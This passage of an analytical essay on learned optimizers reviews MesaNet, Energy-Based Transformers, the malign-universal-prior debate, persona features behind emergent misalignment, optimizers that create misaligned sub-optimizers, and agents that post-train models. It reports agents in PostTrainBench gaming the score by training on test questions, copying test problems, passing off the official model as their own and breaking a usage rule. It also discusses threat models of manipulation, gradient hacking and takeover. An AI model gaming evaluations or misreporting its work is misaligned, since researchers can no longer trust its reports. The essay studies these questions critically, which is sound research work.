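Here k and v are the keys and values, ζ makes older items count less, and the last term penalizes large weights. The layer minimizes this loss with the conjugate gradient method, a fast iterative solver. The researchers designed the solver and the form of the loss, while training determines the keys and values, how quickly ζ discounts older items, and how strong the penalty is.

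The MesaNet models had up to a billion parameters and were compared with other recurrent models and a transformer on perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual text. The largest MesaNet averaged 13.79 over six text collections, about the same as the transformer, while the best earlier recurrent model averaged 13.87. MesaNet needs more computation when it runs 30 solver steps per position, but stopping once the solution was accurate enough reduced the average to about 9 steps without hurting performance.

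On tasks that require recalling details from the context, however, MesaNet scored 41.8% and the transformer 52.3%, although a similar layer had outperformed ordinary transformers on synthetic sequences in the 2023 experiments. So softmax attention seems to do something useful for language that a linear fit doesn't replace, probably including direct lookup. This is another reason not to assume that pretrained transformers mostly run regressions.

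Energy-Based Transformers search over predictions instead of over the weights of an inner model. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, trained a network to assign a number, the energy, to each combination of a context x and a possible prediction ŷ. A low energy means that the two fit together well. The model starts from a random prediction and improves it by gradient descent:

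$$\hat{y}_{i+1} = \hat{y}_i - \alpha \nabla_{\hat{y}}\, E_\theta(x, \hat{y}_i)$$

This resembles predicting a ball's flight by minimizing the action, except that the network learns in training which quantity to minimize. The designers wrote the procedure that searches for the minimum.

In tests on small language models, extra computation improved perplexity by up to 29%, while a standard transformer had no way to spend more on a single prediction. The researchers also compared two models with similar training. The energy-based one did slightly worse on the training distribution but better on three of four other tasks (lower is better):

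| Text | Standard transformer | Energy-Based Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | 31.36 | 33.43 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 49.6 | 43.3 |
| SQuAD (reading questions) | 52.3 | 53.1 |
| BigBench Math QA | 79.8 | 72.6 |
| BigBench Dyck (matching brackets) | 131.5 | 125.3 |

Gladstone and colleagues expect larger gains at the scale of modern language models, but that extrapolates to about a thousand times more data. More search also helps only if the energy has the right shape. When the researchers trained the model without varying the step size, extra steps made its predictions on the bracket task slightly worse.

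### When every update counts as a level

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes a whole model, including its training, as a system of optimization problems. Each problem has its own objective, data and parameters, and the paper sorts the problems into levels by how often their parameters update. For example, a linear attention layer trained by gradient descent has two levels. Training slowly adjusts the weights that produce keys and values, while the layer's memory changes with every new item. The memory's objective rewards a large dot product between the memory's output for a key and the actual value.

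Training with momentum adds another level. Momentum is a running total of past gradients, which keeps the weights moving in directions that many gradients share. Behrouz and colleagues show that updating this total also solves a small minimization problem.

Their mathematics is correct, but it makes levels very cheap. A turnstile that counts visitors also solves a minimization problem, because

$$c_{\text{old}} + 1 = \arg\min_{c}\left[-c + \tfrac{1}{2}(c - c_{\text{old}})^2\right]$$

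The turnstile doesn't search for anything, so it isn't an optimizer on the strict definition. Being able to write a momentum term's update in this form doesn't make the term an optimizer either. Behrouz and colleagues note that they mean levels of a procedure, which differ from the hierarchically arranged problems of classical multi-level optimization.

The framework may still be useful for designing networks. The researchers used it to build Hope, which combines memories that update at different speeds with a module that learns its own update rule. They report promising results in language modeling, continual learning and long-context reasoning. They chose the levels and how they connect, but because Hope learns its update rule, training determines more of its inner procedure than it does in MesaNet, which uses a fixed solver.

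### A loss about data and a goal about the world

An inner regression's objective can differ from the base objective. Suppose the true rule is to double the input, but the context contains only one noisy pair, (1, 2.5). Multiplying by 2.5 gives zero inner error but predicts 7.5 for an input of 3, when the true answer is 6. The inner loss measures the fit to past data, while training rewards good predictions of what comes next. Statisticians call this mismatch overfitting, and a penalty on large weights reduces it.

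A transformer that solves a regression while predicting is a much weaker safety worry than the agent that goes to red objects instead of doors. The regression searches over weights of a temporary model, not over actions. Its loss depends only on data that have already arrived, so later events can't lower it. A stronger solver can only get closer to the best fit, whereas a stronger search for red objects can find more ways to reach them, including ones that nobody wanted.

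The harm from a bad fit comes through whatever uses the prediction, as it did for the ball-throwing agent.

The distinction also depends on what the candidates represent. If engineers trained an Energy-Based Transformer to output a robot's movements, it would search over actions and rank them by their learned energy. It still wouldn't be a mesa-optimizer in the strict sense, because people wrote the search. But nobody would have written the objective, and good results in training would not show which movements it would rank best in a new situation.

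## A predictor that must model optimizers in the world

The small transformers that solve a fitting problem predict numbers from a random process, and nobody chose those numbers to influence the fit. Language models mostly predict what people wrote. Those people had aims, and some knew that a program would use their writing.

Hubinger and colleagues suspect that a network could reuse its machinery for modelling people to do its own optimizing. They infer that tasks which don't benefit from modelling people are less likely to produce mesa-optimizers. Few language tasks would qualify, because, as they also point out, a model of people can help wherever people generated the training data, even if the task isn't explicitly about people. They have no experiment to support their hypothesis, and it conflates several claims that need different evidence.

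### Represented, run, or in control

Suppose a city has a program that predicts which way a delivery driver will go when a bridge is closed. The program *represents* an optimizer if its internal state includes her aim, such as reaching a warehouse quickly. It *runs* one if it compares her possible routes and predicts that she will take the fastest. That comparison is a called optimizer inside the predictor. An optimizer *steers* the program if the forecast depends on how the forecast would benefit that optimizer. For example, if the driver learns that the city times its traffic lights by the forecasts, she might take the main road for a week so that the program expects her there and the city gives her green lights.

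These claims are largely independent. The chess player who knows her opponent's habits can predict his moves without searching for good ones, and a program that compares routes can still use the result only as a forecast. The driver's trick works even on a program that only counts her past trips, without representing her aim or searching for a way to achieve it.

People who worry about human modelling usually argue that if a system runs an optimizer as part of its model of a person, that optimizer will come to steer the system. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter examine a version of this argument that they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. According to this version, a system that can simulate people working out means to their ends must contain the ability to do so itself. The part of the system with that ability would then discover that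 the best means is to gain control over people, and would act on it.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a search for means needs a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what the actions do. For example, in a search for ways to manufacture computers, the actions might be keystrokes that send emails and access a bank account. The search outputs a list of keystrokes, and no computers get made unless something actually sends the emails. If the available actions instead wrote values into the memory of the computer running the search, the search would carry out its plan just by finishing. But a system that imitates people has no reason to set up that problem, because people don't face it.

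This reply is less comforting if other software acts on the predictions. A program that sends the predicted emails does carry out the plan. The plan still reflects the aims, and roughly the skill, of the person the system imitates, so the danger depends largely on who that person is.

A predictor might also contain a search with an aim of its own. Good prediction sometimes requires deciding what to think about, and part of the system could learn to make those decisions with the aim of improving accuracy. Yudkowsky worries that such a part would try to seize resources outside the computer, since more resources allow better predictions. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part needs to know only what its choices do within the current computation. Its choices have never visibly affected anything outside a computation before that computation ended. A model in which they can't affect the outside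 world is simpler and fits its experience equally well, so it should settle on that model.

Their answer relies on a preference for simple explanations, which is also the starting point of the best-known argument that optimizers could take control of a predictor.

### Prediction by the shortest program

The *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior, is an idealized way to predict any sequence of symbols. It considers every program that prints a sequence and gives a program of L bits a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ. The probability of a string x comes from the total weight of the programs that print it:

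$$P(x) \propto \sum_{p \text{ prints } x} 2^{-L(p)}$$

To predict what follows 0101, compare the probabilities of 01010 and 01011.

A small difference in program length makes a large difference in weight. Suppose two programs reproduce everything observed so far, but one is 1,000 bits long and predicts a 0 next, while the other is 900 bits long and predicts a 1. The shorter program gets 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times the weight, so if these were the only candidates, the prior would assign almost all its probability to a 1. If the next bit is a 0, it rules out the shorter program and leaves all the weight on the longer one.

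Running time doesn't affect a program's weight. An instruction to repeat a step 10¹⁰⁰ times is shorter than an instruction to repeat it an arbitrary fifty-digit number of times, so it gets more weight even though it takes far longer to run. A program that simulates a whole universe from its beginning can therefore get more weight than one that simulates a single room, if the universe started out simple and the room is full of detail.

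In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this makes the universal prior *malign*, meaning that agents with their own aims would control part of what it predicts. Mark Xu explained the argument in more detail in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). He begins with an invented programming language that is like Python, except that programmers must type every letter outside quotation marks ten times. Python has a command, exec, that runs quoted text as a program. So the shortest way to write almost any program in the new language is to type exec with each letter repeated ten times, followed by an ordinary Python program in quotes. This shortens a one-line greeting by only one character, but it shortens a long program made mostly of letters by nearly nine tenths. If the new language had safety features that Python lacks, the shortest programs would bypass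 them.

Xu then considers programs that predict what a certain person will type next. Such a program could simulate the person and their immediate surroundings, the whole Earth, or the whole universe. It could also simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. If that other universe is simple enough, this last program may be the shortest, much like the detour through exec.

### How the inhabitants of a program could affect its predictions

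The argument takes five steps:

1. **A program for a universe can be very short.** Xu's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule. Programmers have written it in as few as 6 bytes in one language and 96 in another. He guesses that a starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life would take 8 bytes, and a rule for reading off certain cells as the program's output another 2. His total is about 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000.
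2. **Agents may evolve there.** If the universe runs for long enough, they may come to control much of it.
3. **The agents work out their position.** They find that their physics is simple. They infer that someone elsewhere who uses the universal prior would give weight to a program containing them, and that this program reads its output from somewhere in their universe.
4. **They earn trust.** They arrange the likely output locations to reproduce what a predictor in some other universe has observed, so the program keeps fitting the data.
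5. **They cash it in.** When the other universe faces an important decision, they output a prediction that leads its inhabitants to act in the agents' favor.

Xu argues that a program can predict correctly and then start lying without specifying when to switch. The program contains only the physics, the starting pattern and the read-out rule. The agents work out the strategy, however complicated, by their own reasoning, so it adds nothing to the program's length. This answers the objection that such a program must be longer than one that simply predicts correctly, because it must also specify the switch.

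The ball-throwing agent's predictor also chose among hypotheses, but these were only heights, and a height can't respond to how the agent will use it. Here a hypothesis about physics contains optimizers that can respond to how it will be used. The universal prior isn't an optimizer on the strict definition, since it adds up weights and doesn't pick a best candidate. The agents would be optimizers that the prior represents and runs in full, and they could steer its predictions if the argument works.

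### Counting the bits

The agents' success depends on how long their program is compared with an honest one. They have an advantage because they can ignore most possible users. The weights depend on the programming language used to define the prior, and Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes uses a version of the prior that favors the agents' program. He also guesses that one decision in a thousand is worth influencing. If both guesses are right, the agents can concentrate their efforts by a factor of 10⁹ to 10¹², an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

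A 16-byte universe takes 128 bits to describe, and this advantage is too small to offset them. But an honest program also has to describe a universe, and then the place in it where the observations come from, so only the difference in length between the two programs matters. Xu thinks that singling out a particular important decision takes at least a million bytes, far more than describing a universe full of agents. According to Cohen and Hutter, this reasoning overlooks an equivalent penalty for the agents. The agents choose at random which observations to reproduce, and the chance that they choose ours is small for the same reason that an honest description of our location is long.

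Cohen and Hutter add a more damaging objection. Whatever distribution over important decisions the agents sample from, another program could sample from it directly, with no agents. They think this program would be shorter, and it would have no reason to lie. To compare the two, write U for the bits needed to describe the agents' universe and its read-out rule, R for the bits lost because its inhabitants might not do any of this, and D for the bits needed to define "important decision" directly. The agents have the shorter route only if

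$$U + R < D$$

Xu's figure of 128 bits is a guess at U. D could be large because importance is hard to define in a programming language, whereas evolved agents can recognize an important decision without a written definition. R could also be large. Cohen and Hutter point out that the agents would have to devote considerable resources to pursuing a very abstract benefit, without ever finding out whether they had succeeded.

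Cohen and Christiano debated part of R in 2021, in the comments on Cohen's post *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. Cohen argued that the agents can't tell which feature of their universe the program reads. His example was a small machine with 80 instructions, each of which might write a 0, a 1 or nothing. Even if the agents know everything else about the machine, they face 3⁸⁰ equally likely possibilities, or 127 bits of uncertainty, which no amount of intelligence can reduce.

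Christiano replied that a camera on Earth has the same problem, since only a tiny fraction of read-out rules would pick out exactly its recordings. A civilization that wanted its messages read could arrange star-sized clumps of matter, control the highest-energy events in its universe, build vast numbers of cameras, or do many of these at once. Trying would also take few resources, and a civilization that makes the attempt with a probability of only 1% loses about 7 bits. Cohen objected that rational agents don't act as if a coin flip had revealed the truth, so each such step replaces their reasoning with luck. I think Christiano has the better case about the camera, but that settles only one of the terms in R.

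### What limited computing power changes

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), by a blogger who writes as nostalgebraist, argues that the agents can influence the universal prior but can't predict how anyone would use it. No program can compute the prior, and the agents live inside a program, so they can't calculate it or simulate anyone who uses it. At best they can simulate people who use a practical approximation. But practical methods favor programs that finish quickly, and the agents' program is very slow because it simulates a universe for billions of years before it makes a prediction. The agents therefore have no influence over these faster methods, even though they can predict how people would use them.

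The agents also can't avoid this by simulating everything in detail. The people they want to influence would have to run the agents' own program as one of many, so a detailed simulation of those people would include the agents themselves, running much more slowly. By the time the simulation reached the moment when someone reads the agents' output, that moment would be long past for the agents.

A commenter replied that manipulation doesn't require a full simulation. One of ten experts who advise a government can guess which signals officials will use to decide whom to trust, without simulating the government. The commenter conceded that the problem would disappear for a predictor that made the best possible use of its computing power, because no agent inside it could predict better than the alternatives. Real algorithms fall short of that, so they may find a more efficient predictor inside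 themselves.

A direct remedy is to penalize slow programs. The *speed prior* adds the logarithm of the running time t to a program's length, so its weight becomes

$$2^{-(L + \log_2 t)} = \frac{2^{-L}}{t}$$

A program that is 100 bits shorter than its rival now loses that advantage if it takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as long. This puts agents that first have to evolve at a disadvantage. But Xu reports an argument by Hubinger that even fast programs may not be safe. The fastest way to solve a problem may be to search for a neural network and then run it. The penalty applies to the total time for both steps, and a longer search for a faster network might take more time than that network would save. The network that the search settles on can therefore have more time than it needs for the task, and it could use the extra time to pursue another aim.

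Cole Wyeth had been skeptical of Christiano's argument, but came to take it more seriously, as he explained in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). We know that anything that predicts our universe is part of it, but the universal prior doesn't include this assumption, so it gives a thinking agent's observations no more weight than readings from inside a star. Agents who simulate only decision-makers get this information almost automatically. Wyeth still guesses that the prior isn't malign in practice. The agents' universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early, have enormous computing power and contain beings who care about other universes, and each important moment that passes without interference is evidence against them.

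Commenters on Wyeth's post discussed a guarantee on the predictor's total error. If the predictor considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, that error is at most the length in bits of any good program among them. One commenter found this reassuring, but another pointed out that the guarantee doesn't limit when the errors happen. In the example with a 900-bit and a 1,000-bit program, the wrong prediction adds about 100 bits of error, well within the 1,000 that the guarantee allows. That error would hardly affect the average over a long sequence, even if someone based the most important decision of their life on that prediction.

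### Does it carry over to trained networks?

According to Xu, Christiano applies roughly the same argument to neural networks, which also favor some explanations over others before they see any data. A review below Xu's post goes further and claims the universal prior is incidental. On that view, the attack needs a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the system's observations, and enough reasoning ability to work out what kinds of civilization might be simulating it.

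However, gradient descent doesn't search through every program, and a civilization can't evolve inside a single pass through a few dozen layers. So the version of the argument in which the predictor literally runs the agents has very little bearing on current networks.

The version in which the predictor only reasons about such agents is harder to dismiss. David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the argument doesn't depend much on Solomonoff induction. A reasoner facing a very important decision may conclude that there are many simulations of this moment and only one original, so it is probably in a simulation. The simulators may intervene after the decision. Matolcsi says that if the reasoner takes that possibility into account, the simulators have influenced its predictions, even in the one case where it is not in a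 simulation.

Here an optimizer steers a system that represents it but never runs it, and the optimizer doesn't even have to exist. The failure would be a mistaken belief, or at least one that most people wouldn't want a machine to act on, rather than a leftover goal in the network. A commenter on Xu's post doubted that any such argument deserves more than 95% confidence, given how uncertain it is whether this is even the right way to think. That doubt is sensible for a person, but no one has shown that a trained network would share it, or that one would follow such an argument at all.

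### Whose mistake is it?

The driver who took the main road for a week didn't need to be in anyone's prior. A blackmailer is an even simpler example. Suppose he knows that a bank's software predicts what he will do if the bank refuses to pay. He commits himself to publishing the stolen files if it refuses, so that the software will predict this. The software predicts it correctly, and the bank pays. A wrong prediction might have saved the bank some money, but nobody can design a predictor that is wrong only when being wrong helps.

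Some alignment researchers use cases like this to argue for a narrower notion of inner alignment. In their view, the predictor searched for the most accurate answer and found it, so the fault lies in what the bank asked for and how it used the answer. They say the same of agents in the universal prior, because choosing a prior is part of specifying what we want. If the objective, the data and the prior were all right, the best answer would be a good one. The only remaining inner problem would be that real searches are imperfect and can settle on a candidate that exploits their shortcuts instead of the best one.

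Other researchers object that a problem can be both. Training never provides enough information to score a network on every future situation, so in practice a mixture of the prior and the quirks of the search fills the gaps. Either could introduce agents. The usual test of a prior, whether its average error is low, also does little to guard against rare, catastrophic errors.

For nested optimizers, the argument over the label matters less than the fix the label suggests. A better search would help the ball-throwing agent because its predictor stops too early, but it would not help the bank, which needs a policy of not paying blackmailers regardless of what the software predicts.

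A related dispute is about world models that are easier to read than a neural network. A *Bayes net* is a diagram of variables, such as "rain" and "wet street", with probabilities that connect them. To answer a question, a program passes messages along the connections until the probabilities are consistent. One participant asked whether such a program counts as a mesa-optimizer, since message passing is arguably an optimization algorithm. It doesn't under the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, because programmers wrote the procedure and training only supplied the contents of the net.

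The participant also asked whether a different optimizer could somehow be encoded in the procedure. The reply was that the Bayes net was only a concrete way to think about world models, and that nobody had explained how training would produce such a tidy one. This leaves the question open for messier models. Even in a tidy one, a variable for "what the thief does next" could get its probabilities from a stored table or from a search over the thief's options. The diagram is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart you would have to look at how the model computes that variable.

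### Characters inside language models

Language models predict text by many kinds of writers and fictional characters, so they are the natural place to look for modelled optimizers. Cohen and Hutter discuss a scenario by Gwern Branwen in which a model comes to treat its recent output as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. It continues the story in the usual way, and the AI takes over the world. They reply that the model imitates human authors, who don't know how to take over the world. An author can write that a character seizes power, but the text wouldn't contain a working plan, so the character's actions wouldn't succeed even if someone connected them to the internet.

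This is a good answer to the extreme scenario, but it doesn't cover ordinary harm. A character doesn't need a superhuman plan to give bad medical advice or write insecure code.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes something of that sort. Researchers at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code or incorrect advice, and it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. They compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using sparse autoencoders, which break the activity down into features that are easier to interpret. Several features corresponded to misaligned personas, and a "toxic persona" feature had the greatest effect. Strengthening it made the misalignment worse, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment. Further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behavior.

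The answers changed when the researchers changed the feature, which is good evidence that the model represents a kind of character and that this representation affects what it writes. The result is also a plausible example of a modelled character's traits carrying over into the predictor's own behaviour. But the experiment doesn't show that the model performs a search. The feature could make text typical of malicious speakers more likely through amortized computation, without any process that compares possible answers by how much harm they would do.

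The Sokoban experiments went further, because researchers could watch partial plans grow, meet obstacles and disappear. Comparable evidence for a persona would be a set of candidate answers inside the model and a quantity that ranks them by the persona's aims. Changing those aims should then change which candidate ranks highest, without changing the candidates or the model's beliefs about their effects.

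## An optimizer that creates another optimizer

Unlike a persona inside a language model, which exists only while the model computes it, a created optimizer can keep running after its creator has stopped. This makes a difference between their objectives harder to correct. *Alignment Problems All the Way Down*, a self-described exploratory post, considers what happens when the creator is a mesa-optimizer. Training doesn't reliably give a network the objective its programmers chose, and according to the post, there is no obvious reason why the network would do better when it makes its own optimizer.

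### Three levels in a maze

The post numbers the places where an objective can go wrong:

- **Level 0:** between what people value and the base objective they write down.
- **Level 1:** between the base objective and the mesa-objective, which is the usual inner alignment problem.
- **Level 2:** between the mesa-objective and the objective of an optimizer that the mesa-optimizer creates.

The numbering can continue for as long as each optimizer creates another.

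One of its examples is a maze whose exit is always at position (10, 10) during training. The base objective is to reach the exit, but the agent learns to head for (10, 10) wherever the exit is. To find a route, it then makes a new algorithm, which tries to get as far from the origin as possible. If p is the agent's final position, the three objectives are

$$\min_p \lVert p - \text{exit} \rVert, \qquad \min_p \lVert p - (10,10) \rVert, \qquad \max_p \lVert p \rVert$$

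Suppose the maze is a grid of 10 by 10 squares, numbered from 1 to 10 in each direction. The square farthest from the origin is (10, 10), so all three objectives select the same square and training can't tell them apart. Now put the agent in a grid of 20 by 20 with the exit at (4, 17):

| Objective | Target in the small maze | Target in the large maze | Distance from the true exit |
|---|---|---|---|
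| Reach the exit | (10, 10) | (4, 17) | 0 |
| Reach (10, 10) | (10, 10) | (10, 10) | 9.2 |
| Get far from the origin | (10, 10) | (20, 20) | 16.3 |

The post compares this to the game of telephone, in which a whispered message gets less accurate with every player. According to the post, the base objective should be more similar to the mesa-objective than to the objective one level further down. This is only a tendency. If the exit could be on any of the 400 squares, (10, 10) would be closer to it in 334 cases and (20, 20) in 55, with 11 ties. In those 55 cases, the second error partly cancels the first. (10, 10) is closer so often partly because it is near the middle of the large grid, so no square is very far from it.

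The agent could also catch this particular mistake, because it still has its own objective and can reject a route that doesn't end at (10, 10). The route-finder here is a called optimizer, and its caller can check every answer. A creator that has handed over control, like the shop owner who went abroad, can no longer do that.

### From natural selection to paperclips

The post applies the same levels to a longer chain. Natural selection favors reproduction, but it produced people who want food, happiness, status and sex. A person then builds an AI to maximize the number of paperclips, thinking that a paperclip factory will bring some of these things. Training might give the AI a learned optimizer with yet another goal, which would be a failure at Level 3. Human happiness is still related to reproduction, but turning all available iron into paperclips, including the iron in human bodies, is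 not.

The first link in the chain is a loose analogy, since natural selection doesn't represent fitness anywhere and isn't an optimizer on the strict definition. The level numbers also depend on where you start counting. The factory owner gave the AI the wrong objective, which is a Level 0 problem if you start with her but a Level 2 problem if you start with natural selection.

Still, the chain shows that something produced by one selection process can deliberately make optimizers, as people routinely do when they write search programs. It remains to be shown that a trained network can do the same.

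### Is middling competence the dangerous range?

According to the post, a mesa-optimizer with little competence can't create another optimizer, so the problem doesn't arise. A very competent one can give the optimizer it creates the right objective, or avoid creating one when that would be a mistake. The danger is at intermediate competence, where the system can create an optimizer but can't align it. Competence usually grows during training, so a network might pass through this range even if it ends up beyond it.

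This treats creating and aligning as two fixed hurdles, with the second one higher. But how hard it is to align an optimizer presumably depends on how capable that optimizer is. Write P(s) for the capability of the strongest optimizer that a system with skill s can create, and A(s) for the strongest it can reliably align. The system can get into trouble whenever

$$P(s) > A(s)$$

Suppose a system with skill 10 can create an optimizer of capability 15 but can only align one of capability 12. If both abilities grow in proportion to skill, a system with skill 100 can create an optimizer of capability 150 but can only align one of capability 120. It is just as exposed as before, and becoming more competent will not help. The post's reassuring claim about high competence holds only if A, the capability a system can align, catches up with P, the capability it can create, and the argument does not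 guarantee that.

High competence could instead lead to restraint, since a system that knows the limits of A can decline to build anything beyond them. The post allows for this, but knowing one's limits is a separate ability from building things well. The post acknowledges the difference when it compares the middle range to people who can create a dangerous technology but lack the wisdom to control it.

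Agents that are bad at research aren't clearly safe either. On the usual account of mesa-optimization, gradient descent can produce an optimizer by accident, even though the algorithm contains no information about optimizers. Such an agent could do the same, without understanding the result, if someone gave it a training script and enough computing power.

### One pass through a network, or a program that keeps running

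A network seems unlikely to be able to create anything lasting in a single pass, because its weights stay the same and most of its internal activity is gone once it produces an output. The post describes a network that simulates a crude computer in its own activity and runs a second optimizer on it, but calls this incredibly unlikely. Alternatively, the network could influence its own training, which alignment researchers call gradient hacking, so that gradient descent writes the new optimizer into its weights. A network with that much control would probably have better ways of achieving its objective.

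These obstacles disappear when people let a model write and run programs. A short program that finds the shortest route between two towns is an optimizer, because it compares candidates by an explicit score. A coding assistant that writes one has therefore created an optimizer. This is usually not a concern, because the program only searches over routes and the user can delete it. The same access would let a model run a program that trains another network, with far less predictable results.

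The post's most detailed story requires such access, or some other control over training. A language model learns to classify scientific papers, and part of it becomes an optimizer that writes summaries. The summarizer then trains a helper to describe equations in words, and scores each description by its own judgment of quality. The helper learns to write descriptions that the summarizer accepts, whether or not they are true. In a worse version, the helper has a different goal, such as producing the longest text it can. It gives good descriptions until the summarizer depends on them, then uses its outputs to control the summarizer.

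The two versions need different fixes, because checking descriptions against the equations would expose the first helper, while the second would pass every check until it had become indispensable.

### Should we avoid learned optimizers altogether?

The post originally concluded that we should prevent mesa-optimization instead of trying to align mesa-optimizers. Aligning one mesa-optimizer wouldn't be enough if it could create another that was misaligned. Controlling a moderately competent system also requires predicting its mistakes.

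One commenter replied sarcastically that the best way to avoid failures of general AI, then, is not to build it. Others made a similar point seriously. They argued that powerful AI needs both learning and planning, so it will contain learned optimizers, and that competing developers won't give up the added usefulness of such systems. The author answered that AI could probably surpass people in many important areas without optimizing at run time. Researchers found no search in some networks that navigate or predict, which lends this claim some support, though only on small tasks.

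Another commenter wanted alignment to be *hereditary*. A model would have a technique for creating optimizers that gives each new one the base objective and teaches it the same technique. The author accepted this as a possible route but thought the theory was far from ready. Even a model with the right objective could search badly and create a misaligned optimizer by mistake. The ball-throwing agent, which had a good goal but a poor predictor, made this kind of mistake.

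In a note added in July 2023, the author called the post confused and withdrew its main advice, which was to avoid mesa-optimizers. That no longer seemed a coherent aim to the author, and it sounded like never building powerful AI. The author also said that the post nearly reaches some important problems, including robust delegation.

*Embedded Agency* uses the term *robust delegation* for the problem of an agent that wants to make a more intelligent successor to pursue its goals. In one sense the first agent has all the power, because it decides what to make, but in another sense the successor has it, because it is much more intelligent. Even a successor that wants to help has to work out the goals of a creator that is less intelligent, is easy to manipulate, and perhaps thinks in the wrong concepts.

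When the problem is posed this way, high competence doesn't seem to solve it, because the successor is always more competent than the system that creates it. *Embedded Agency* also mentions a logical obstacle. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove that a statement is true whenever it has a proof in that system, then the system can already prove the statement. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. So a consistent reasoner can't prove that all its own proofs are sound, let alone those of a stronger successor. In practice, developers rely on testing instead, but tests can miss problems.

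*Embedded Agency* treats the alignment of helpers inside an agent as a separate problem, *subsystem alignment*. An agent that wants to save the world may need money, so it creates a sub-agent that cares only about making money. The sub-agent proposes a plan that looks profitable but would destroy the world. The sub-agent has exactly the goal its creator meant to give it, but that goal was safe only as long as something with the larger goal supervised it.

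Agents that each behave well alone may not behave well as a group either. In *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, researchers at Anthropic report that teams of AI agents found solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents.

### Agents that train other models

Language-model agents now train other models, so researchers can observe what one system does when it trains another. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how well such agents carry out *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Each agent received one of four small base models (up to 4 billion parameters), one of seven benchmarks, internet access and a single H100 GPU for ten hours. It got no starter code, data or human help. The rules prohibited training on the test questions or submitting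 a different model.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma-3-4B, whose base model scored 0%, at writing short Python functions. The agent's first training attempt used 203,178 examples and timed out after almost six hours, only 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, trained again and got a score of 28.7%. It then tried 30,000 examples with two passes through the data, got 37.3%, and submitted that model.

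The best agent overall, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the versions that their developers had post-trained. Much of the improvement came from teaching the models to follow instructions and answer in the right format. The base models could already get 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Agents beat the developers on a few narrow targets, such as calling software functions, where one agent trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89%, compared with 67% for Google's version. However, Google wanted a general assistant, while the agent only had to do well on one benchmark.

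Later agents do better. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports that on Qwen3-4B, one of the four base models, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 36.48%, compared with 44.81% for the official model and 4.52% for the base. These figures cover only one model, so they aren't directly comparable with the four-model average, but they suggest the gap has narrowed.

The agent may be a mesa-optimizer. Most of the agents wrote several versions of their training script, up to ten in some cases, and refined them. This is a search over training recipes, scored by the benchmark. Nobody gave the agents that procedure, so it must come from what the underlying models learned. However, a lot of the search happens outside the network, in files and test results, and the objective comes from the prompt. The agent as a whole, the model together with its tools, is a good candidate for an optimizer. No one has looked for a search inside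 the network, which may simply have learned to use less data after a timeout.

The models that the agents produce needn't be optimizers either. A small model can fill in a function call correctly without comparing alternatives. Gradient descent is the only part that certainly optimizes. The agent picks the loss function and data and starts the training, as the programmers do in the usual story. The agents also have their own Level 0 problem, because they aim for a high benchmark score but all relied mainly on *supervised fine-tuning*, which rewards a model for imitating example answers.

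### When the agent games the score

The clearest mismatch in PostTrainBench is between the researchers and the agents. In a wider set of runs, a language model that checked for cheating flagged contaminated training data 23 times, across five agents. MiniMax M2.5 trained on all 448 questions of a science benchmark, repeated ten times. Opus 4.6 copied test problems and renamed the functions. Kimi K2.5 gave up after several failed attempts and submitted the official model as its own. GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted early on that it wasn't allowed to generate data through OpenAI's paid interface, but did so several hours later, probably because the rule had dropped out of its context.

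Only some of these look like the deliberate pursuit of a wrong goal. The last could be forgetfulness, and in other runs GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on evaluation data that the dataset's publisher had labeled "train".

Rank and colleagues see a correlation between capability and rule-breaking because the best agent was also flagged most often, with 12 flags in 84 runs. The evidence for this is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro came second with 21.6% and had no flags, while Kimi K2.5 cheated on four benchmarks and scored only 10.3%.

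These agents kept control of the models they made, since a model that has memorized the test does exactly what the agent built it to do. The problem is one level up, between the agent and the people who asked for a better model, and it would remain even if the agent could align its creations perfectly.

Some researchers now train models specifically to post-train other models. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) generates large numbers of post-training tasks and trains a model on records of agents solving them. Other systems leave the model unchanged and add structure around it. DataMaster, for example, keeps alternative ways of preparing the data in a tree. In such systems people supply part of the search, whereas RSI-Dojo is meant to put the ability into the model's weights. If it produces a model that searches internally over ways to train other models,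 that model would be a mesa-optimizer that works on creating further systems. The training tasks alone don't show that RSI-Dojo produces such a model.

### Agents that repair alignment failures

If alignment has to be inherited, a creator needs to be able to align what it trains. Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a version of this ability at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to correct ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, flattery and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

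Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read what the others had found, ranked a few possible methods, wrote up the best one and submitted its code to a monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scored the result. For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

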